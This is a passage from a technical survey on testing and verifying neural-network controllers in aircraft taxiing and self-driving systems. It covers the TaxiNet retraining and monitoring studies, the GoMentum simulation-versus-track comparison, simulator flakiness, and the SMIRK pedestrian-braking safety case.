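To find which part of the system was at fault, the researchers repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network's errors rather than from the controller.

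A better network may not be the only remedy, and may not always be possible. Where a crossing hides the markings, a single picture may not contain enough information to locate the centreline. A designer could instead have the aircraft hold its course across the gap, or add another sensor. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) models TaxiNet's controller and the aircraft's motion but lets the network's estimates take any value, to work out how accurate the network has to be.

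### Retraining the network

Fremont and colleagues first generated a new training set with the Scenic program they had used for testing, taking one image from each random scene. They kept the number of images and the training settings the same as for the original network, so the main difference was the choice of images. They also trained a version on evenly spread scenes chosen by Halton sampling.

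| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original choice | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, with extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random set plus 20% more random scenes | 85% | not reported |
| Random set plus 20% from scenes likely to cause failure | 82% | not reported |
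| Random set plus 20% from the crossing | 73% | not reported |

With random scenes, the share of runs that met the requirement rose from 55% to 82%, and the retrained network performed consistently throughout the day and under every cloud type. The difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance, which can move a result from 4,000 runs by about a percentage point either way. The fall from 3.9% to 0.6% in runs that left the runway is much too large to come from chance in the choice of test scenes. But the paper reports only one network for each training set, so some of the difference could come from randomness in training.

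Neither of these two networks handled the crossing well. The researchers therefore changed the Scenic program to raise the share of training scenes starting between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 20% to 50%. They also raised the share from the first 400 metres from 20% to 35%, because the network had trouble there too. The resulting network had the best overall score, with 86% of runs meeting the requirement and 0.5% leaving the runway. At the crossing, the aircraft rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Along the rest of the runway, it did worse than with the two earlier retrained networks. Because the number of pictures was fixed, adding more from the crossing left fewer from elsewhere, and the researchers suggest that a larger training set might help.

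The researchers also showed that a search can find the right places to emphasise. Cross-entropy sampling draws a batch of scenes, shifts the probabilities towards those that went worst, and repeats. They applied it to the network trained on random scenes. After about 1,200 runs, the probability assigned to starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres had risen from 10% to 79%. An engineer could have identified that stretch this way without ever looking at the airport map.

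The last three rows of the table show that the obvious repair, collecting the failures and training on them further, can fail. The researchers took the network trained on random scenes and continued its training with 20% more pictures. Ordinary scenes helped slightly, scenes likely to cause failure did not help, and pictures of the crossing reduced the success rate to 73%. This is possibly because pictures with hidden markings push the network to rely on weak cues that mislead it elsewhere, but the experiments do not test this.

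The best network still failed in 14% of runs, and the one trained on evenly spread scenes failed in about one run in six. Fremont and colleagues call 14% clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. The improvement was also easier to achieve than it may look, because the new training pictures came from the same simulator, runway and range of weather as the tests. The rise from 55% to 82% shows that the new network handles fresh scenes of the kind it trained on, but it is weak evidence of how the network would perform on a different runway or with a real camera in the rain.

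### A monitor that slows the aircraft down

If retraining leaves some failures in place, another option is to detect them while the aircraft is moving. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, built a monitor for TaxiNet in four steps:

1. Render the camera picture at a large number of positions and headings, and record how TaxiNet would steer at each.
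2. Use these steering commands to calculate which starting states lead off the runway within 8 seconds.
3. Render pictures at random states and label each one as failing or safe according to that calculation.
4. Train a second neural network to predict the label from the picture alone.

Step 2 avoids simulating a full run from every state. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) reports a later version of this analysis that took about 15 hours. It estimates that simulating a million runs at 6 seconds each would have taken about 70 days.

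The analysis revealed a failure that Fremont and colleagues had not reported. In the morning, the network sometimes mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. At night, the marking was too dark to be mistaken for the centreline, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting point. From other starting points, however, darkness hid the centreline too, and the aircraft left the runway.

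The aircraft's shadow, however, had little effect in this study. The name TaxiNet covers several networks. The one in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* has 24 layers, while the one that Katz and colleagues studied uses input images of only 8 by 16 pixels. The version in the monitoring work averages neighbouring pixels before it makes an estimate, and Chakraborty and colleagues attribute its steady performance under different clouds to this averaging. A list of failures therefore applies to one version of a network, and engineers have to repeat the search when the network changes.

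The researchers also tried labelling pictures by the size of the network's error, but this worked badly. From some states the aircraft taxied safely despite large errors, while from others small errors took it off the runway. The braking classifier had the same problem, since many of its misses did no harm.

The aircraft slows by 0.01 metres per second each time the monitor flags a picture. On one runway, this reduced the share of starting states that led to failure from 25.75% to 18.24% in the 2023 study and to 14.83% in the 2024 study. The braking is very gentle, since at 25 pictures a second an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop, even if every picture were flagged. Some failures may have been delayed rather than prevented, because a slower aircraft takes longer to reach the runway's edge and the calculations covered only 8 to 10 seconds.

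Making the monitor more sensitive also makes it raise more false alarms. Chakraborty and colleagues set its threshold so that it should catch 99.5% of failing pictures, using conformal prediction, which chooses the threshold from a separate set of labelled examples. That rate is guaranteed only if new pictures resemble those examples. In tests at an unfamiliar time of day on five runways, two of them new to the monitor, it caught 99.2% of failing pictures on average, compared with 98.0% at an ordinary threshold. Its overall accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8%, and to about 71% at San Francisco, one of the new airports, so the aircraft would often slow down unnecessarily. The monitor also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, because its training pictures contained none.

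### Proofs that use generated pictures

Proving that TaxiNet is safe would require a mathematical description of every picture the camera might take. Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates runway pictures. They trained it on 10,000 X-Plane pictures from a 200-metre stretch of runway, as the generator in a generative adversarial network. The generator in such a network learns to produce pictures that another network cannot distinguish from those in the training set.

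The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's offset, its heading, and two values that account for other differences between pictures, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives a single network that takes these four inputs instead of the 128 pixels of a picture, which is few enough for software that analyses neural networks to handle.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the largest and smallest steering angles the joined network could produce. They then used these angles to find every cell the aircraft could enter next. If no sequence of these steps from a cell leads off the runway, every starting offset and heading in that cell is safe. The calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a cell that fails this check may still be safe.

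The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any sideways position within its limits if its heading error is fairly small. If it starts anywhere on the runway within 10 degrees of the right heading, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds. Most of the starts that could not be proved safe were near an edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards.

The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work, so they could not have found the shadow problem through the proof. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) analyses the aircraft's motion in continuous time and reports that the proof also assumes the controller updates once a second. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft rolls 5 metres between updates.

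Random disturbances can also be analysed statistically, without a generator. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline at an angle of 10 degrees. The question was whether it would be within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres, with a probability of at least 90%. The number of runs needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

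where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the estimated probabilities and $\beta$ is the chance of exceeding it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this gives 381 runs, however large the network is. The aircraft did not meet the target. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, had already searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would make a taxiing network fail. Noise of this kind is easier to define than a shadow or a runway crossing, but an engineer learns less from it about which pictures to add to a training set.

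*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the 2021 generator's two extra inputs with physical quantities such as lighting. The original inputs have no direct physical meaning, so a proof that covers a range of their values does not correspond to any clear range of conditions. The smallest new model for the taxiing problem has 50,000 parameters, compared with 2.76 million in the original generator, and reproduced unseen X-Plane pictures more accurately. Akinwande and colleagues tested their proof method on emergency braking instead of taxiing because others had since verified the taxiing benchmark. Their generators also learned from simulated pictures, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generators to the camera they replace.

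## A self-driving car on a test track and the gap between simulation and reality

The braking and taxiing failures all happened in simulators, and a real car or aircraft might not fail in the same situations. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulation with reality for one traffic scenario by simulating the scenario many times and repeating selected tests with a real car.

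The track was GoMentum Station, a closed test site near San Francisco with 19 miles of road. The car was a Lincoln MKZ with cameras, satellite positioning and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It ran a 2019 version of Baidu's Apollo software, which also drove the simulated car.

### Choosing seven tests out of 1,294

The team first built a digital copy of part of the site. They drove around that area recording lidar scans and photographs, merged the scans into a 3D surface that included the bumps and cracks in the road, and covered the surface with textures from the photographs. They then loaded the copy into LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator.

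In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection and meets a pedestrian who pauses partway across the road. Three values define each test:

- the delay between the car moving off and the pedestrian starting to walk (7 to 15 seconds)
- the distance the pedestrian walks before pausing (4 to 7 metres)
- the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds).

The requirement was that the car's centre stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres, so a pedestrian 2.4 metres from the car's centre could be almost touching the bumper or well clear of the door. Breaking the requirement therefore doesn't always mean a near-collision.

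The researchers wrote the scenario in Scenic and simulated 1,294 random tests, and 2% of them (about 26) broke the requirement. Most of the unsafe tests formed one cluster, in which the pedestrian set off fairly early and paused after a short walk. Other unsafe tests had long delays, but the team left these out because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

The researchers chose seven tests to run on the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2). Three had passed, but with values close to those of failed tests (M1 to M3), so a small error in reproducing them on the track might turn a pass into a failure. The last two had passed, as had the tests with similar values (S1 and S2).

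On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The team wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a set distance, but the equipment did not support this, so an operator started a countdown when the car moved off and launched the dummy by hand when the countdown ended. Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

### What happened on the track

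| Test | Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | unsafe | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | marginally safe | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | marginally safe | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
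| M3 | marginally safe | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | safe | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | safe | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of the test cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and that 93.3% of the safe ones were also safe there. These are percentages of runs, not of test cases. On the track, 5 of the 8 runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, and 14 of the 15 runs of the other five tests were safe. In the collision, the car braked, inched forward several times while the dummy stood still, and then hit it.

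Neither percentage is precise. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91% for the first and 68% to 99.8% for the second. The difference between the two groups is better supported. If the simulated result had no bearing on the track result, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur less than 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because runs of the same test are not fully independent. All 23 runs used the same intersection, kind of pedestrian movement and version of Apollo, so they are weak evidence of how often simulated failures in general will happen on a real road.

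M3 shows why relying on a single score is risky. It had a larger simulated distance than S1, yet one of its track runs was a near miss. The team had classed M3 as marginal because of the failures around it, and in this case those failures were a better guide than M3's own distance.

The researchers then replayed the track data to look for causes. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo's planning software seemed to be at fault, because it kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining run, which was the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They analyzed only the track runs, so the simulated failures may have had different causes. An engineer who fixed the cause found in simulation would still need to repeat the track test.

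### How far apart the simulated and real runs were

Some of the disagreement came from the hand-launched dummy rather than from the simulator. To reduce this effect, Fremont and colleagues took the actual delay, walking distance and pause from four track runs and simulated each run five more times with those values.

The researchers compared the car's paths using two measures. The Skorokhod metric gives the largest mismatch in position or time between two paths, so a path that is one metre off at a single point scores 1. Dynamic time warping averages the mismatch over the whole path, so a path that is one metre off throughout scores 1.

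| | Real run compared with its simulations | The five simulations compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Worst mismatch (Skorokhod) | 5.1 to 10.9 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Average mismatch (time warping) | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

If engineers could prove that the worst mismatch between simulation and reality is small, they could transfer a guarantee from simulation to the real car. A mismatch of 5 or more is far too large for this when the required distance is 2.5 metres.

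The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly account for a slight uphill slope. Other possible causes include simplified sensor data and running Apollo on different computers in the car and in the simulation. The experiment could not measure how much each contributed, but other studies have examined some of these causes more closely.

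### Camera images

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale electric car with its digital copy on an 11-metre indoor track. It tested three neural networks that steer from camera images. While the car drove, the images were distorted with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. Each of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength ran for one lap in simulation and one on the real track.

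They scored each lap by how badly the car failed and how early. The score was the same in both environments for 165 combinations (58%), worse on the real car for 76 (27%) and worse in simulation for 44 (15%). The car left the track without recovering in 152 of the simulated laps and 191 of the real ones, so on the whole the simulator made the car look safer than it was.

Deliberate attacks had the opposite result. The researchers altered the images with a pattern calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. Of 36 combinations, 20 had the same score in both environments and the other 16 scored worse in simulation. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise in real images makes the pattern less effective. A simulator can therefore hide some weaknesses in a network and exaggerate others.

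These figures reflect more than the difference between real and simulated images. The researchers trained one copy of each network on simulated images and another on real ones, so the two cars were not running identical software. Each combination ran only once in each environment, so some of the differences may be chance variation between laps.

### Vehicle movement and timing

Stocco and colleagues also compared 50 undistorted laps per network in each environment. The networks' steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and reality, but the car's position in the lane did, so comparing only the networks' outputs would have made the simulation seem accurate. The real car took a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often, possibly in part because the simulator left out the delay between a steering command and the response of the mechanical parts.

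Using more real equipment in a test does not necessarily remove this problem. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests both simplify important parts of real dynamics and sensing. Mixed-reality tests, which combine real and simulated surroundings, made perception more realistic without worsening control or safety.

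Timing errors can also come from the connections between programs. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Pro-SiVIC sent sensor data every 40 milliseconds, but the program running the warning system could not keep up and missed about one message in five. Each missed message left a gap of 80 milliseconds. At 25 metres per second, the highest speed in the tests, a car travels 2 metres in that time instead of 1. The researchers therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result, and they concluded that the lost messages then had no effect on the results.

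### Other road users

On the GoMentum track, the closest distance in M2 varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs of the same test. Launching the pedestrian dummy by hand probably caused part of this variation, since a dummy that sets off slightly later meets the car at a different point in the car's turn.

People and cars also move differently in different simulators. Borg and colleagues repeated 400 PreScan scenarios in Pro-SiVIC, using the same starting positions and speeds. In all 400 PreScan scenarios, the car and the pedestrian had come within 1 metre or half a second of colliding. In 125 of the Pro-SiVIC repeats, they did not come that close.

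Neither study measures how a real person would react to the car. The GoMentum dummy followed a fixed line in simulation and on the track, and it stood still while the car crept towards it. A real pedestrian might step back, or hurry across and make the situation worse. Because the track test and the simulator share this simplification, comparing them cannot reveal its effect.

### Different results from identical tests

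Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test. The LGSVL simulator gives identical results for identical inputs, so the differences among the five repeated GoMentum simulations must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

In other cases the simulator itself is the cause. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, studied CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. According to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), they found that a third of the driving scenarios were potentially flaky, because of bugs and the way the simulator renders images. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations and concurrency, where several processes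 run at once and may finish in a different order each time.

The rate of flaky tests varies a good deal between set-ups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that only 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure, and discards them. This makes the dataset cleaner, but it may also remove some of the most informative tests, because tests close to the boundary between safe and unsafe are among the most likely to change their result.

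It can also be hard to tell whether two runs were identical. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed in the scene. Two runs with the same settings might therefore contain different traffic without the tester knowing.

Flakiness is a particular problem for falsification, because if a test's score varies by half a metre between runs, an improvement of 20 centimetres may be noise. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studies how flaky simulators affect testing.

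### When two simulators disagree

Repeating a test cannot reveal an error that a simulator makes every time, but a second simulator that does not make the same error might. Borg and colleagues ran the same warning system with the same settings in two simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and simplified the scene to a straight road with one pedestrian. In each simulator, a genetic algorithm generated 400 scenarios while searching for dangerous ones. They counted a scenario as unsafe if the car and pedestrian came dangerously close and the system failed to detect the pedestrian.

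The number of unsafe scenarios was similar in the two simulators, 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. But when the researchers ran each of these scenarios in the other simulator, only 78 of PreScan's 229 (34%) were still unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, compared with 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 (90%) in PreScan.

Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared, 106 did so because the car and pedestrian no longer came close. In the other 45, the two still came close, but the system detected the pedestrian. In 38 other scenarios, the system detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed her in Pro-SiVIC.

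An engineer would draw different conclusions from the two sets of results. In PreScan, the failures depended mainly on the car's speed, while in Pro-SiVIC most of them depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only rule that held in both was that every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more was unsafe.

Some measurements agreed much better than others. The closest distance between the pedestrian and the warning zone in front of the car differed by at most about a metre in 87% of scenarios. The shortest time to collision differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios when they ran in PreScan, partly because the system recorded a fixed value of 4 seconds whenever its sensor detected no one. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and choosing measurements that depend less on a simulator's internal workings.

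*Two is Better Than One* (2023) turns this advice into a procedure for lane-keeping software. It tests the software in two general-purpose simulators and prioritizes failures on which they agree. The combined results predicted failures on a digital copy of a car better than either simulator did alone. But the digital copy is also a simulation, so this is only indirect evidence about a real car. Agreement can also be misleading if both simulators omit the same thing, such as steering delay. And if engineers ignored every failure that only one simulator found, they would miss any real failures that the other did not reproduce.

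### Looking for the scenario in real recordings

Developers of self-driving cars have large collections of recorded drives, which may already include a scenario that caused a failure in simulation. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding it. An engineer writes the scenario as a Scenic program, and the algorithm looks for recordings that the program could have produced. The engineer can then run the detector, or another component, on the real images to see whether it still fails.

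The algorithm doesn't look at the images themselves. It uses labels that give each road user's position, direction, lane and behaviour (such as following a lane or turning left) at each moment. The search has four steps:

1. Translate the Scenic program into a set of rules for what each road user may do next.
2. Pair each road user in the program with one of the same type in the recording.
3. Take a stretch of the recording and check that its first moment fits the program's starting conditions.
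4. Go through the stretch moment by moment, checking that every paired road user does something the rules allow. If one doesn't, try another stretch or another pairing.

For example, a program might describe a car that follows its lane and changes lane when it comes within a certain distance of a stationary car. That distance can be anything from 1 to 15 metres. Suppose a recording shows a car 20, 14, 10, 6 and 1.4 metres from the stationary car at successive moments, and it changes lane at 10 metres. The recording fits the program, but it would not if the car had changed lane at 20 metres.

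Kim and colleagues tried this on four traffic scenarios, using five 20-second videos from Boston for each. They compared their algorithm with two general-purpose AI models that can answer questions about video.

| Method | Correct answers | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic query | 80% (16 of 20) | 0.06 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 60% (12 of 20) | 41 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 | 45% (9 of 20) | 6.3 seconds |

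The difference in speed is large, but the difference in accuracy between the query and GPT-4o is only four videos and could easily be due to chance. Both AI models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The algorithm's mistakes came from wrong labels. In one video, the labels for a car turning left switched between a left and a right turn. Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer for the labels it receives, but that answer can still be wrong about the video if the labels are wrong.

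The running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the recording but exponentially with the number of road users in the program. With eight road users, there can be 40,320 pairings to check, and the search exceeded its 10-second limit, so busy intersections would be difficult to handle.

The study tested only the search. The researchers wrote the four scenarios by hand and did not run a driving system on the matching videos, so there are no results yet on how many simulated failures recur with real images. Recordings also allow only open-loop tests, so they cannot show whether a miss would have ended in a collision. If the search finds nothing, the scenario is missing from that collection but may still happen on the road.

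### Deciding what to run again and what to take to the track

Since results vary between runs, one safe run is weak evidence of safety. M3 was unsafe in one of its three track runs. If its true failure rate is one in three, a single run has a 67% chance of being safe, and it takes eight runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At GoMentum's 10 to 15 minutes per run, that is up to two hours for one test. Repeating a test in simulation is faster, but it still leaves less time for different tests. Fremont and colleagues suggest using the spread of repeated simulations to choose track tests, because a test with steady results is more likely to be reproducible on the track. A test with widely varying results may still deserve attention, since the variation can mean that the driving software is too sensitive to small changes.

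Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, propose assigning each test to a set-up accurate enough for its purpose. One test may need only a simple model of the car's motion, while another needs a more detailed model or a real vehicle. They report that experts still commonly judge a simulation's accuracy by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data by eye, which falls well short of formally qualifying a simulator.

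Some track time should go to tests that passed in simulation. In the small-car study by Stocco and colleagues, 25 of the 86 combinations that had passed in simulation (29%) failed on the real car. To find these failures with fewer real tests, the researchers measured each network's uncertainty during the simulated lap. They ran every image through the network 64 times, switching off randomly chosen parts each time, and recorded how much the steering angle varied.

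Testing only the more uncertain half of the 86 combinations on the real car would have taken 42 tests and found 21 of the 25 failures. The paper reports the four missed failures as 5%, which is their share of all 86 combinations. They are 16% of the real failures, and in all four the car left the track and did not recover.

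## A pedestrian-braking system and its safety case

A safety case for a learned component has to explain which failures matter, how rare they must be, and why the tests are good evidence, but few complete ones are public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues therefore built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and published its code, its data and a full safety case for its learned component (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). SMIRK runs only in the Pro-SiVIC simulator, and its makers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

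### How SMIRK decides to brake

The simulated car has a radar and one forward-facing camera. SMIRK brakes only after five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates that the car will hit it in less than 4 seconds at their present speeds.
2. A neural network finds a pedestrian in the latest camera image. The network is YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used object detector, which the team trained from scratch on simulated images.
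3. A second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the detected pedestrian resembles those in the training images. It compresses the picture and then tries to rebuild it. This works well for familiar pictures, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object, which SMIRK rejects.
4. A set of handwritten rules confirms that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
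5. The software applies the brakes fully.

Steps 3 and 4 can only prevent braking. They reduce the risk of stopping for a traffic cone, but they also add ways to miss a person. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object in all later images.

### From hazards to numbers

ISO 26262, the older vehicle standard, deals with harm from malfunctions. But a car using SMIRK could hit someone even if every part worked as designed, because the network might fail to recognise a person in unusual clothing. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers such harm. Under this standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a function's limits. If the resulting risk is too high, they change the function or restrict where it operates. They then test known hazardous scenarios (verification) and search for unknown ones (validation). The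 standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

A hazard analysis starts from possible harm and works back to its causes. At a workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, or braking for something that is not a pedestrian, can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. To cover both hazards, the system requirement is that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

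The team turned this into numerical limits for the learned component. It may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres and make false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. The limit on false detections is much stricter because the team assumed that a driver is watching the road, so it would not suit a driverless car.

The hazard analysis explains why one limit is stricter than the other, but not why the limits have these values. For instance, the requirement to detect 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres came from an example in published guidance, and the team then checked in its own trials that it was workable.

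The analysis also led to a very narrow operational design domain. SMIRK is for single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so they could complete the safety case. A real car would need a reliable way to switch SMIRK off when it started to rain or a second pedestrian appeared.

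### The six stages of AMLAS

The team organised the evidence using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It has six stages, each ending in an argument that supports the overall safety case, and it calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence.

| Stage | What developers have to show | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
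| 1. Scoping | What the system's safety requires of the learned component | System description, operating conditions, hazard analysis |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements capture those needs | Numerical limits, and a formal inspection by the project partners |
| 3. Data | The data suit the requirements | Data requirements, and automated checks of distances, positions and colours |
| 4. Learning | The developers trained the network properly, and it passes their own tests | Training log and 139,526 test images |
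| 5. Verification | The network passes on data that played no part in its development | 208,884 images, tested by engineers who had not developed the network |
| 6. Deployment | The component works inside the complete system | 38 simulated scenarios, repeated with small changes, and a log of known errors |

The data had to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, they had to include distances from 10 to 100 metres, and each box had to fit tightly around the whole pedestrian. The team generated 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, varying their speed, direction and distance, and 20 for each of five plain shapes.

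The developers trained the network on only three of the figures, all adults in casual or business clothes, and one shape, a cylinder. They kept a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for verification. This is a harder test than the one for the retrained TaxiNet, whose training and test scenes came from the same program. But training and verification still used the same road and simulator.

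The simulator limits the evidence about ghost braking more than the other evidence. A simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it, so the network never received images of the signs, animals and rubbish that a real camera would record. Borg and colleagues consider this lack of variety an important limitation.

### Detection results

The table gives the results on the verification images.

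| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the network's performance because the total includes images with no pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian within 80 metres, the network detected the pedestrian in 99.9% on its own and in 98.0% with the autoencoder.

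The network alone made too many false detections, so SMIRK needed the autoencoder to meet its requirements. But not every false detection would cause ghost braking. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. About half of the network's 330 false detections were children whose boxes did not overlap enough, and braking for them would have been right. The rest were mostly pyramids.

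The autoencoder rejected all the pyramids, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Roughly speaking, it prevented 165 false detections of pyramids but added 2,762 misses. This comparison is somewhat biased against the autoencoder, because shapes appeared in only about 2% of the verification scenarios. On a road with more such objects, it would prevent more false detections.

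The misses were unevenly distributed among the three figures. These counts cover all distances:

| Figure | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

Borg and colleagues identify children as the hardest group to detect, but nearly all the children SMIRK missed were more than 80 metres away, where they occupy only a few pixels. With the autoencoder, SMIRK missed 24% of children beyond 80 metres and 0.6% of those closer.

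The construction worker is a more serious problem because the misses that the autoencoder added were all within 50 metres. The three figures followed the same routes, so each should account for about a third of the images at that range. On that assumption, SMIRK missed the worker in 8% to 9% of his images, which is above the 7% limit. It still passed because the limit applies to all pedestrians together. The autoencoder may have rejected the worker because his clothes differed from those in the training images. Training on a wider range of clothing might help.

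### Deriving whole-system tests from the hazards

To test the complete system, the team wrote scenarios for each hazard. For missed pedestrians, they listed the factors that could affect detection or braking and divided each into classes: three starting positions, three distances, six human figures, three walking speeds, five directions and three car speeds. They reduced the resulting 2,430 combinations to 25 by pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of classes at least once. The rationale is that combining two factors is enough to reveal many faults. They wrote another 13 scenarios with shapes to test for ghost braking.

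SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. It also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%. The network took at most 52 milliseconds to process an image, within the 100 allowed.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. Both count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. In one, the pedestrian was 15 metres away at the start, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. Full braking in the last second or so before impact should have reduced its speed by several metres per second, and the paper does not explain why this didn't happen.

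The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked in all eight runs of them, counting repeats. Even if these runs had been drawn at random from ordinary driving, they would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%, so they do not show that the missed images are harmless.

### Stopping for unfamiliar objects

Unlike SMIRK, a valet-parking system from the car-parts maker DENSO brakes for unfamiliar objects. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a car that parks itself at up to 2.8 metres per second. Stopping is the safe choice because the car has no driver to take over and, at that speed, can stop in about 0.6 metres at full braking.

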